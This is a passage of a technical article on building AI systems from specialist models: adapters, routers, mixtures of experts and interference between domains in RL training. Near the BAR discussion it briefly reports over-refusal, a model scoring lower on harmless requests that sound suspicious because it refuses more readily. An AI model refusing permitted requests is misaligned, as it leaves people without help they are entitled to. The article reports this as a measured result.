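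LoRA fell short in three situations. When the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, learning became less efficient. Large batches sometimes hurt LoRA more than full training, and raising the rank didn't help. Adapters also worked noticeably worse when the researchers added them only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and left out the layers that hold most of the weights. An attention-only adapter with 250 million weights did worse than an adapter with 240 million weights in those other layers. The original LoRA paper had recommended adapting only the attention layers, and many later papers followed it.

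Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, extended the comparison beyond mathematics. They used RL to train two sets of specialists in five domains, one with LoRA and one with full training. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, with each specialist tested in its own domain:

| Test | Starting model | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 14.6 | 39.9 | 39.6 |
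| Science (GPQA) | 46.0 | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v6) | 45.9 | 50.9 | 52.3 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 25.9 | 42.8 | 42.0 |
| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 58.6 | 64.9 | 63.5 |

The largest gap between LoRA and full training on any test was 1.4 points, which favoured LoRA once and full training once. Results were similar for a 4-billion-weight model. So for RL specialists of this size, the choice between an adapter and full training hardly affects quality.

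The evidence for LoRA is weaker on tasks far from ordinary text. *Atomistic Language Models Understand and Generate Materials* (2026) describes language models that work with the atomic structure of materials. LoRA was good enough for understanding and generating structures, but the version that edits them needed full training. In a direct comparison on the generating version, full training beat rank-8 LoRA on every measure. The LoRA version also got worse at following instructions, sometimes producing image links or repeating itself endlessly, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that LoRA forgets less. Rank 8 is fairly low, so a larger adapter might have done better.

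### One server, many adapters

The main practical attraction is that one server can hold the base model once and many adapters beside it. For an input $x$, the software computes

$$W'x = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}B(Ax)$$

The large multiplication, $Wx$, uses the same matrix for every task, so a server can do it for a whole batch of requests together, then add each request's small correction. A developer who needs only one specialist can instead add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, which removes the extra step but produces a full-size model that serves only that task.

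Even small adapters won't all fit in fast memory if there are enough of them. *MinT* (2026) describes a system that keeps the adapters in use in memory, loads others when a request needs them, and can return to an earlier version of an adapter if a new one performs poorly. Its developers created and checked a catalogue of a million adapter versions. This tested the system's record-keeping, but not whether a million adapters would be useful.

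Switching adapters between two separate requests takes little time if both adapters are already in memory. Switching in the middle of a conversation takes longer. As a model reads, the software stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. An adapter changes those results, so a coding adapter that takes over from a chat adapter after 50,000 tokens can't safely use the chat adapter's cache. The model has to process the conversation again.

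### Mind Lab's Macaron models

The AI company Mind Lab, which also runs MinT, has built its main product this way. It released Macaron-V1-Preview in June 2026, according to KrASIA's *Mind Lab puts continual learning to the test with Macaron-V1*. The base is GLM-5.1, a Z.ai model with 744 billion weights. Mind Lab's documentation, *Macaron V1 Preview 749B*, lists five adapters, one each for general chat, personal tasks (such as planning and calendars), coding, generating user interfaces, and operating a computer. Each conversation starts with the chat adapter, which can pass the user's message to another adapter and takes over again afterwards.

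Mind Lab's release text, *Macaron-V1-Preview*, describes a rule for deciding which tasks share an adapter. Tasks that need similar skills and patterns of reasoning are grouped together, so that learning one can help with the others, while tasks that differ sharply get separate adapters. In the full version, released in August and built on the newer GLM-5.2, a single adapter handles both personal tasks and operating a computer, which reduced the total to four adapters.

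The two versions also handled the cache differently. For the Preview, Mind Lab experimented with letting a new adapter reuse the old one's cache. This lowered accuracy by an amount that Mind Lab called acceptable but did not publish. *Macaron-V1* (2026), the report on the full version, describes a cleaner method. Each adapter receives its own earlier turns in full and only a summary, of up to 192 tokens, of what the others did. When an adapter returns to the conversation, its text begins exactly as it did before, so the server can reuse that adapter's own cache and process only the new text.

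Choosing an adapter and writing the summaries took nearly a third of the time in a test of 48 requests. The average turn took 4.68 seconds: 0.54 to choose, 3.17 to answer and 0.97 to summarise. Any effect on quality was too small to detect. On a set of simulated delivery tasks, the adapter for personal tasks scored 0.636 when used directly and 0.632 within the full system, and scores varied by around 0.02 between runs.

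The saving in storage is much larger. Mind Lab says each adapter has a billion weights, but the published files contain 7.69 billion values each, about 1% of the base. Even so, the base and four adapters together contain 774.8 billion values, while four separate full-size specialists would contain 2.976 trillion, almost four times as many. Mind Lab doesn't claim that its system answers faster than four separate models would.

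There is also no good evidence yet that separating the skills made the model better. The release text for the Preview says that chat, tool use and coding conflict when they share weights, and that a merged model ends up worse than its specialists. But *Macaron-V1* acknowledges that Mind Lab never trained a single adapter on everything with the same budget, so the conflict motivated the design but has not been demonstrated. Mind Lab reported that the Preview beat its base model on several benchmarks. However, it attributes the largest late improvement on one of them, VitaBench, to a training loop that improved the model's prompts and then trained on the better results, which a single adapter could also have learned from.

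### What separation gives a developer

The strongest argument for adapters, whatever the benchmark results, is that they can be removed. Training an adapter leaves the base weights $W$ unchanged, so removing it restores the base model exactly. Joint training and distillation don't allow a single task's training to be switched off in this way. If an adapter for warmer conversation makes medical answers less accurate, as warmth training did in Ibrahim and colleagues' models, a developer can switch it off for medical questions.

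Separate adapters also keep specialists from degrading one another. A merge has to compromise wherever two task vectors conflict, and a distilled student may learn only part of what a specialist learned, as MiMo-V2-Flash did in web research. With adapters, the mathematics specialist that answers a user is the same one that the mathematics team tested, so the retained gain is 100% as long as the system picks the right adapter. In Mind Lab's test, the chat adapter picked correctly for 99% of 6,448 requests, but those requests came from the adapters' own training data, so new ones may be harder.

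Separate adapters also make responsibility for mistakes clearer, since Macaron's logs record which adapter produced each answer. A team can replace its own adapter without changing anyone else's weights. Mind Lab also hopes to combine adapters from different companies, or to give each user a personal one, but has tested neither.

The guarantee covers only the weights, so adding an adapter can still change how the whole system behaves. The new adapter may receive requests that another one used to handle well, or write a misleading summary that a later adapter uses.

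### Requests that need two skills

Keeping specialists separate is a weakness when one request needs two of them. The reply to the worried friend has to be kind and get the 2% right in the same sentence, so it can't be divided between an adapter for warmth and one for mathematics. The earlier request for a program and a note is easier to divide because it has two distinct parts.

Macaron sends the whole message to one adapter and leaves any parts of the request that adapter doesn't handle to later turns of the conversation. According to *Macaron-V1*, Mind Lab has an experimental planner that splits a message into parts and combines the answers, but doesn't yet use it in the product. A developer could also train another adapter on a combination of tasks, such as explaining medical statistics kindly. That works for combinations common enough to anticipate, and it is joint training again on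 a smaller scale.

### Adding adapters together

The tempting shortcut is to switch on two adapters at once and add their effects:

$$W' = W + B_1A_1 + B_2A_2$$

(The scales are 1 here to keep the formula short.) This is task arithmetic, and it has all the problems of merging. Each adapter was trained to correct the base model without the other's changes present.

There is also a way to get the sum wrong. Since an adapter comes as two matrices, a developer may add the $A$s and the $B$s separately, but

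$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

and nobody trained the last two terms to do anything. Take the two-by-two adapter from before and add a second one with $B_2 = (0.1, 0.3)$, as a column, and $A_2 = (1, -1)$. Adding the products and adding the parts give very different changes:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.0 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

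Even summing adapters correctly gives unpredictable results. When Wu and colleagues merged their five LoRA specialists, the merged models scored about a point lower on average than the specialists, but instruction following fell far more. Mind Lab's routed Macaron system avoids this problem by never adding adapters together. Mind Lab also published a single-model version of the Preview, but *Macaron V1 Preview 744B Merged* (2026) warns that it isn't equivalent to the routed version and may behave differently.

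Training adapters in sequence is safer in one respect, because the second adapter learns with the first's changes in place. For the materials model, the developers permanently added the first adapter to the base before training the second. But this makes the second adapter depend on the first, so developers can no longer remove either one freely.

### Apple's adapters and the problem of a new base model

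Apple made it practical for ordinary app developers to train adapters. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model of about 3 billion weights that runs on Apple devices, and a programming framework that supports LoRA. A developer could train an adapter to give the shared model specialist knowledge or a fixed style, or to avoid including a long prompt full of examples in every request. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* suggests 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one, and says a Mac with 32 GB of memory is enough for training.

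Each adapter takes up about 160 MB. Apple had compressed the base model to around two bits per weight, so its 3 billion weights would occupy about 750 MB. By that estimate, an adapter is about a fifth of the size of the model it modifies, and if five apps each had one adapter, the adapters would take up more space than the model. Sharing a base therefore saves much less on a phone than on Mind Lab's servers.

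The bigger difficulty was that each adapter worked with only one version of the base model. An adapter is a correction to a particular $W$, so it no longer fits if Apple changes $W$, much as specialists from different starting models don't merge. Apple told developers to train a separate adapter for every version of its toolkit and to keep them all on a server, so that each device could download the one that matched. Developers also had to test each adapter again for quality and safety. Merged and distilled models also need new work when the base changes, but the company that changes the base usually does that work, whereas here app developers had to retrain whenever Apple chose to change the model.

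Apple has since ended the arrangement. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on its developer forum, a developer who asked for a version that would work with the 2026 operating systems was told "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". According to the toolkit's page, its last release doesn't work with those systems. Miller (2026) reports in *iOS 27 adds new opt-in setting for sharing data* that iOS 27, the iPhone version, reached the public on 14 September 2026. An app that relied on a custom adapter now needs another method on updated devices.

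Apple gave no reason. It had always advised developers to try better prompts first, because adapters take work to train and retrain. A stronger base model also leaves fewer tasks that need an adapter. In Apple's own tests, human graders preferred the new 3-billion-weight model to its predecessor on 45.6% of prompts and the predecessor on 23.3%. Apple still uses adapters for photo-editing features built on its image model, according to its June 2026 account of the new models. It controls both the base and the adapters there, so it can update them together. For text, its most powerful on-device model has 20 billion weights, most of them in expert modules, and loads only the 1 to 4 billion that suit the request.

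## The case for routing each request to an expert

Separate specialists are useful only if *routing*, the choice of which one handles each request, works well. Keeping a specialist model separate, like using an adapter, avoids the losses that merging or distillation can cause. Telling a request for a proof from a request for a story should also be easier than building one model that is excellent at writing both.

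A *request-level* router sends each message to one complete model. A *token-level* router is part of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) network and chooses which of the network's expert modules will process each token. One bad choice by a request-level router can spoil a whole answer, while a token-level router makes thousands of small choices per answer.

### Routing whole requests

To train a request-level router, a developer usually runs every candidate model on a large set of questions and records which ones each model gets right. The router then learns to predict those results from the question alone, before any model has started to answer. Lu, Zhang and colleagues describe the usual set-up in *The Routing Plateau* (2026). For a question $q$ and a model $m$, the router estimates $\hat p_m(q)$, the probability that the model will answer correctly, and picks the model with the highest value of

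$$(1-\lambda)\,\hat p_m(q) - \lambda\, c_m$$

where $c_m$ is the cost of using the model, on a suitable scale, and $\lambda$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much the developer cares about cost.

One of the simplest routers chooses the model that did best on similar training questions. It finds them by turning each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looking for the lists closest to the new question's. More elaborate designs hardly improve on this. Lu and colleagues compared 21 methods on five benchmarks, and the similarity method averaged 76.95%, against 77.01% for the best. The best routers still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which would always find a model with the right answer if there was one. Training eight routers more thoroughly, on more than ten times as many questions and with larger networks to read them, raised their scores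 by only 1.24 points on average.

Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn which models are good in general, so they fail on questions where a usually weaker model is right. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) reports the same weakness. On 410 questions that at most three of the candidate models could answer, two leading routers got only 24.6% and 23.2% right.

These results are less discouraging for specialists than they look, because those routers had to predict which model would solve a particular problem. A router for specialists may only have to recognise that the problem is mathematics. Mind Lab's chat adapter nearly always made that kind of choice correctly, though it was tested on familiar requests.

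### How often the router has to be right

Suppose each specialist scores 90 in its own domain and 60 elsewhere, and a generalist scores 82 everywhere. If the router picks the right specialist with probability $p$, the system averages $90p + 60(1-p)$. It equals the generalist when

$$p = \frac{82 - 60}{90 - 60} = 0.73$$

so the router has to be right at least 73% of the time. With five equally common domains, a router that guessed would be right 20% of the time and the system would score 66. A router that was right 95% of the time would bring the score to 88.5. But if better training raised the generalist to 88, the router would have to be right 93% of the time just to match it.

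The break-even figure also applies to single requests. A developer who keeps the generalist available can use a specialist only when the router's confidence in its choice is at least 73%. If the router reaches that confidence on 60% of requests and chooses correctly for 95% of those, the system averages 85.9, even though the other 40% all go to the generalist. This setup requires training, testing and serving one more model.

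*ScoutRoute* (2026) reports results for a router on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The router sent 72.86% of the questions to a mathematics specialist, which got 86.27% of them right. Other models answered the rest with 73.68% accuracy. Overall accuracy was about 82.9%, so a generalist that scored 83% would have done as well on this test without a router. The accuracy gap between the two groups of questions was about 13 points, much less than the 30 in the invented example, though one group may have been harder than the other.

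A more serious doubt is whether the models people route between today are specialised enough. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six commercial routers in 14 settings on 800 questions. They compared each router with a random choice between a cheap model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and a strong one, Opus 5, with the odds set to match the router's average cost. The routers all scored lower than the random choice, by 1.0 to 10.5 points, and only the smallest of these gaps could easily be chance.

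Many of the routers did identify the kind of task, since most sent nearly all the questions from one source to the same model. This helped little because, as Wang and colleagues argue, general-purpose models differ too little in their strengths. *LLMRouterBench* found that no single model led in every domain, but a model's lead in a domain can be too small to make up for the router's mistakes. Neither result rules out routing between true specialists, which would differ by design. The 800 questions also included no fiction or open-ended conversation, where differences between models may matter more.

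### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI brought request-level routing to a very large number of users when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. ChatGPT used a fast model for most questions and a slower reasoning model for harder ones. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router chose between them in real time, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals from real use, including when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. OpenAI said at the time that it planned to combine the models into one in the near future.

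The router brought reasoning models to many people who would not have selected them themselves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, Altman said the share of free users who used reasoning models rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers who did rose from 7% to 24%. But some users disliked having the choice made for them, and OpenAI soon let people pick automatic, fast or thinking mode.

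On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription, so they got the fast model unless they asked for reasoning. In its *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI said it made the change to maximise choice. The Decoder, citing a WIRED report, adds that reasoning models cost more to run and that they could take minutes to answer, which reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users.

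OpenAI withdrew automatic switching from Plus and its more expensive Pro subscription on 14 September 2026, having largely carried out its plan for a single model. In August, OpenAI had announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that one model would give these subscribers both quick answers and deeper reasoning, with a slider to set how much it thought. GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October, works in much the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* lists four levels of thinking that use GPT-6 Sol and a fifth, also called Pro, that uses a different model. Asking ChatGPT to "think harder" no longer changes the level on Plus or Pro. Business customers can still have ChatGPT add thinking automatically, and OpenAI kept automatic switching for safety.

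Choosing between a fast and a slow model is harder than it sounds. In a standard statistical model that Wang and colleagues use, a language model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $d$ correctly with probability $\sigma(\theta - d)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The benefit of using the stronger model is then

$$\sigma(\theta_{\text{strong}} - d) - \sigma(\theta_{\text{weak}} - d)$$

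If the two models' abilities are 2 and 0, the stronger model is 46 percentage points more likely to be right on a question of difficulty 1. Its advantage is only 4 points at difficulty −3, because both models nearly always succeed, and at difficulty 5, because both nearly always fail. To get the most correct answers for a given budget, a router therefore has to send questions of middling difficulty to the stronger model and leave the easiest and hardest ones to the cheaper model.

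OpenAI's experience is weak evidence about routing by kind of writing. Its router used the type of conversation as an input, but it chose mainly between speeds and had no fiction or proof specialist available. If specialists were all the same size, slow answers and high costs would matter less, but changes of voice would matter more, since a proof specialist and a fiction specialist would probably sound less alike than OpenAI's fast and slow models did. Even with those models, OpenAI wanted extra thinking to feel like the same model taking longer, without a shift in tone or style.

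OpenAI also still specialises models by use. It tuned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and offered it only in ChatGPT's Chat mode, while a different version continued to run Codex and Work, an agent for longer tasks. Users do the routing themselves when they choose which product to open.

### Routing each token

In each layer of a typical language model, attention comes first, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with several, $E_1, E_2, \dots$, and adds a small router. If the list of numbers $h$ represents a token at that point in the network, the layer computes

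$$\sum_i g_i(h)\, E_i(h), \qquad g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$$

Here $W$ is the router's weight matrix, and the softmax function turns the router's scores into positive shares that add up to 1. A token in the middle of an equation might get shares of 0.7 for a mathematics expert, 0.2 for a general one and 0.1 for a code expert. Many networks save computation by running only the experts with the largest shares.

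By the time a token reaches the router, attention has already added information from the preceding text. The router can therefore give the experts different shares for the word "positive" in a proof than in a message from a frightened friend. Developers can train the router with the usual next-token loss, which increases an expert's share wherever that improves the predictions, so they don't have to label each token with the right expert.

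A token-level router can still learn to choose the wrong expert. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) examined networks with general, legal and biomedical experts. It found that routers with random starting weights became strongly biased towards the general expert during training, and their accuracy on legal and biomedical text fell substantially. Routers first trained to tell the domains apart kept choosing the right expert. Domain labels for whole texts may therefore be useful, even when the router works on single tokens.

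### From Branch-Train-MiX to BAR

Developers usually adopt mixtures of experts to get a bigger network without a matching increase in computation. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) instead used one to combine specialists it had trained separately. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), and compares it with two predecessors.

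Branch-Train-MiX (BTX) (Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) trains independent copies of a model on different domains, combines them into a mixture of experts with a router, and then trains the whole network further. The copies can become very different before they are combined. FlexOlmo (Shi et al., 2025) limits this divergence by keeping the original model in the network and training only the new expert's feed-forward layers. The shared layers, such as attention, stay frozen, so every expert learns to work with the same ones. Both methods were for pretraining, and BAR extends the idea to fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

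Ai2 started from a version of its Olmo 2 model with 7 billion weights, which it had already trained for chat and instruction following. It added mathematics, code, tool use and safety in three stages:

1. **Train each expert separately.** The new expert trains in a network of two, beside a frozen "anchor" that holds the original model's feed-forward weights. The mathematics and code experts first trained on large collections of text from their domains, a step called mid-training, and then went through supervised fine-tuning and RL. The tool-use and safety experts had supervised fine-tuning only.
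2. **Merge the experts.** The four new experts and the anchor go into one network. Where the separate runs changed the shared layers, BAR averages the results.
3. **Train the router.** Everything else stays frozen, and the router learns from 5% of the fine-tuning examples, with every domain represented.

FlexOlmo's rule of freezing the shared layers worked for mid-training but failed in later training. During RL on mathematics, the reward did not improve. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which the feed-forward layers can store, while later training changes behaviour and has to alter attention as well. Tool use also relies on new special tokens for calling functions, and the model can't learn what they mean if the layers that read and write tokens are frozen. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with those layers frozen and 46.4 with them unfrozen. BAR therefore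 freezes all the shared layers in mid-training, unfreezes the layers that read and write tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and unfreezes everything for RL.

The experts also needed general training. Fine-tuning the mathematics expert on mathematics alone cut its chat score from the original model's 48.9 to 15.7. Adding general examples kept the chat score at 40.9 and raised the mathematics score from 33.6 to 41.9.

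### How BAR compares with retraining

Morrison and colleagues tested the combined model on 19 benchmarks in seven categories. The overall score averages all seven categories, including knowledge and reasoning, which the table leaves out.

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Full retraining, with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |
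| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Post-training rerun on all domains | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| BTX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 |
| Averaging separate models, no mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 42.6 |
| Averaging separate models after mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 5.9 |

The separate experts had scored 55.8 in mathematics, 50.4 in code, 46.4 in tool use and 94.6 in safety, so BAR kept nearly all of their skill in their own domains. Plain averaging after mid-training produced a model that barely worked, probably because the long extra training had moved the specialists' weights too far apart. This failure is the strongest evidence for routing in the comparison, because BAR combined experts that had also been through mid-training.

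BAR's 1.3-point lead over the post-training rerun is harder to interpret, because BAR's mathematics and code experts had mid-training and the rerun did not. Some of the lead may come from that extra data. Full retraining, which also included mid-training, scored 1.4 points higher than BAR, mostly because of code. BAR is also a bigger network, with five sets of feed-forward weights instead of the single set in each retrained model.

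In return, BAR lets developers replace one part at a time. When Ai2 replaced a code expert trained on older data with one trained on newer data and with RL, the combined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. Adding RL to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score from 43.2 to 56.2. No other category fell by more than 0.5 points in either case, and only the expert and the router needed new training. If a developer adds five domains one by one, and each takes one unit of training, retraining on everything each time takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units, while training only the new expert takes five, plus a little for the router. However, a new anchor model requires retraining every expert, much as Apple's developers had to retrain their adapters for a new base model.

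Morrison and colleagues say that adding experts didn't damage the existing ones, but their detailed results are mixed. As they added experts in code, tool use and safety to the mathematics expert, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 40.0 to 31.6. The score on the easier GSM8K rose from 75.8 to 80.8, so the average for mathematics hardly changed.

They also argue that separate training protects safety. In a single pipeline, RL on mathematics and code comes last, and because safety has no automatically checkable RL data, these later stages can make the model lose some of the safety behavior it learned earlier. The safety scores fit this account, since BAR scored 94.0 and the two retrained models scored 92.8 and 90.4. But the paper doesn't report safety before and after the late RL stages of a single pipeline, which would test the claim directly. BAR may also have outscored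 the post-training rerun because it refuses more readily. The rerun model did worse than BAR on three of the four tests of harmful requests, but it scored 98.8 to BAR's 88.0 on a test of harmless requests that sound suspicious.

BAR normally runs all five experts on every token. With four active it scored 48.2, but with only one it unexpectedly fell to 31.1, about the same as the starting model, and its mathematics score dropped to 12.2. If the router were picking the right expert for each token, one expert should have been enough for most mathematics. Instead, BAR seems to blend its experts in proportions that change from token to token. This makes it more like a flexible form of merging than a way of selecting one expert, and it means that each extra expert adds computation to every answer.

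### A proof told as a story

A request-level router has to pick one specialist even when a request calls for two skills. For example, a user might ask for a short story in which a woman waiting for her second test works out, through valid steps, that she has only a 2% chance of being ill. The mathematics specialist may write a sound proof that is barely a story, while the writing specialist may make a mistake in the reasoning of an otherwise moving story.

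In the earlier example, whichever specialist gets this request scores 90 on one half of the job and 60 on the other, or 75 on average. The generalist scores 82, so it does better even when the router is perfect. If a mistake in one half spoils the whole answer, as in a proof, the specialist scores only 60. Suppose instead that mixed requests like this one score 75, and that the router is right 85% of the time on ordinary requests. The specialists then average 85.5 on ordinary requests, and their overall advantage over the generalist disappears once a third of all requests are mixed.

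The developer could use both specialists in turn, with one writing the proof and the other turning it into a story. The story might leave out an assumption that slows the scene down, so the mathematics specialist would have to check the result. That takes three passes where a generalist needs one, which may be worth it for a textbook but hardly for a casual question.

A token-level router suits this request better because it weights the experts for each token instead of classifying the whole request as mathematics or fiction. It can favour one expert in the middle of a calculation and another in the description of the waiting room. A blend of experts may work best for choices that involve both, such as when the nurse should mention the test's error rate. BAR doesn't show that this works, because it has no expert for fiction and none of its 19 benchmarks is designed to test a proof and a story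 together. Its chat score was also about 10 points lower than the starting model's, even though the anchor preserved that model's feed-forward weights. The averaged attention layers and the influence of the other experts may both have contributed. A developer who wants good prose from such a network would probably need to train an expert for it and include mixed requests in the router's training.

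### A conversation that changes subject

A user might spend ten messages on the proof and then write, "Mine came back positive. What does that mean for me?" A router that uses only the latest message may fail to detect that "positive" refers to a medical test, since the words could also belong to a mathematics lesson. A router that weights every message equally may keep choosing the mathematics specialist because of the first ten.

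OpenAI's router could change models partway through a conversation. According to an October 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models. The notes don't report how often it missed sensitive parts or mistook other parts for sensitive ones. Wang and colleagues' tests of commercial routers don't measure this either, because they cover only single questions.

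Switching models also causes problems when the new model is the right choice. The new model has to process the whole conversation again, as a new adapter normally does. It also has to continue from another model's replies, which set the tone and may include promises about what would come next. A developer can avoid needless switches by requiring stronger evidence to switch than to stay, but this makes the wrong specialist more likely to write the first reply after a real change of subject. In this conversation that reply matters most, because it is the user's first answer about their own result.

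A mixture of experts has no such handover. The same network processes every message, its cache remains valid, and each expert's share can change as soon as the subject does. Whether the shares change correctly depends on the router's training. BAR's router learned from the experts' fine-tuning examples, so a developer who expects conversations to move from a proof to a personal fear would do well to include such conversations in the router's training data.

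## Whether the kinds of training interfere with one another

A generalist can be weak in one domain, such as fiction, for three reasons, and only one of them is a strong argument for training specialists. All three involve the *gradient* of each domain's reward, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that reward fastest. Joint RL follows the sum of the domains' gradients.

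The gradients from proofs and fiction may conflict, so that changes that improve proofs make stories worse. They may instead be compatible but differ in size, so that the domain with larger gradients dominates each step. Or the run may include too little fiction for the model to get good at it, which is the most likely explanation for GPT-5.2's prose. A developer can rescale unequal gradients or add more fiction and still have one model. But if the gradients conflict, more training on fiction makes the proofs worse. Using separate weights for each domain avoids this conflict.

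### Testing for conflict

The usual test for conflict is the cosine of the angle between two domains' gradients, $g_a$ and $g_b$:

$$\cos(g_a, g_b) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|}$$

A small step for one domain also helps the other if the cosine is positive, makes little difference to it if the cosine is near zero, and harms it if the cosine is negative.

Suppose a model has two weights, and the gradients are $(2, 1)$ for mathematics and $(-1, 1)$ for writing. Both gradients raise the second weight, but they move the first in opposite directions. Their cosine is $(-2 + 1)/(\sqrt5 \times \sqrt2) = -0.32$. A small step $\eta d$ raises a domain's reward by about $\eta\, g \cdot d$, which gives these results:

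| What the step follows | Direction $d$ | Change in mathematics reward | Change in writing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics alone | (2, 1) | +5η | −η |
| Writing alone | (−1, 1) | −η | +2η |
| Both | (1, 2) | +4η | +η |
| Both, with writing counted six times | (−4, 7) | −η | +11η |

The model still improves at both mathematics and writing when trained on them together, but more slowly, and it makes only half as much progress in writing. In the last row, the cosine between the gradients is still −0.32, but the model now gets worse at mathematics. The cosine alone therefore can't predict the damage, because the sizes of the gradients also matter.

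### Gradients of unequal size

Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured gradient sizes in three models with 3 or 7 billion weights. In one set of runs they mixed programming, competition mathematics, financial questions and a number puzzle called Countdown, and in another, three sets of mathematics problems of varying difficulty. Each prompt was equally likely to come from any task in the mix, so dataset size couldn't skew the results.

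In the 7-billion-weight model, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the competition mathematics gradient. In the other set of runs, the squared length of the basic arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the gradient for harder problems. The arithmetic gradient was therefore up to 5.7 times as long, which is like giving arithmetic a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high.

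This would be reasonable if a large gradient meant that the model had more to learn, but programming had one of the smallest improvements in reward, and arithmetic improved least in the second half of the run. Wu and colleagues also tried drawing more prompts from the tasks with larger gradients. The average test score fell in five of six comparisons, most sharply from 69.67 to 66.00, and rose slightly in the sixth. Neither answer length nor reward level explained why some tasks had larger gradients.

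These experiments show that the imbalance exists but don't measure how much it harms performance, because the researchers left correcting it to future work. Even if the harm is large, the natural remedy is to rescale the gradients within a joint training run.

### Five domains trained apart and together

*To Mix or To Merge* directly tests how much domains help or hurt one another. The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, after supervised fine-tuning on many domains. From it they trained five specialists for 400 steps each and one generalist for 1,000 steps, then tested them all on nine benchmarks. The table shows one benchmark from each domain, with a column for each kind of RL.

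| Test | Before RL | Mathematics | Code | Science | Instructions | Tool use | Joint RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 51.3 | 70.4 | 55.2 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 54.6 | 73.4 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench v5) | 55.9 | 59.6 | 65.0 | 57.7 | 60.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.7 | 58.5 | 46.6 | 53.8 | 49.6 | 46.1 | 53.6 |
| Instructions (IFBench) | 38.4 | 40.1 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 59.5 | 40.8 | 61.2 |
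| Tool use (BFCL v3) | 50.1 | 50.3 | 50.6 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 59.1 | 60.7 |

Mathematics training helped with the science questions more than science training did, perhaps because those questions depend more on reasoning and calculation than on knowledge. Specialists rarely did worse than the starting model outside their own domains. Across the nine benchmarks, only three of the 36 such results were below the starting model's score, none by more than 0.74 points. Specialists trained in other domains were hardly better at tool use than the starting model, yet joint training improved tool use more than training on tool use alone did.

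Joint RL averaged 61.18 over the nine benchmarks, and a model distilled from the five specialists averaged 61.57. Joint RL took 10,051 GPU hours, while the specialists took 15,779 and the distillation another 1,452, which gives the 58.3% cited earlier. With the specialists limited to 200 steps each, or 1,000 in total, the merged model averaged only 57.03. In Xiaomi's work, too, joint RL came fairly close to the distilled model.

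Merging the specialists in pairs did more damage. The code specialist alone scored 65.00 on LiveCodeBench v5. Merging it with the mathematics specialist using TIES lowered the score to 60.42, and merging it with the instruction-following specialist lowered it to 59.30. The science specialist lowered it by about a point, while the tool-use specialist raised it to 66.49. Merging with the code specialist also raised the mathematics specialist's AIME 2025 score from 70.42 to 72.44, so one pair can show transfer in one direction and interference in the other. The losses in code are less certain than these scores suggest, because on a newer version of LiveCodeBench only the merge with mathematics scored below the code specialist.

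Averages can also hide interference within a domain. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the joint model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12 and worse on nine. The success rate on one problem rose from 5% to 55%, and on another it fell from 81% to 58%.

### When mixed training does harm

Other experiments with the same algorithm found much larger losses. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which had not been through supervised fine-tuning, on mathematics, code and logic puzzles. These are its average scores in each domain and over all seven tests:

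| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
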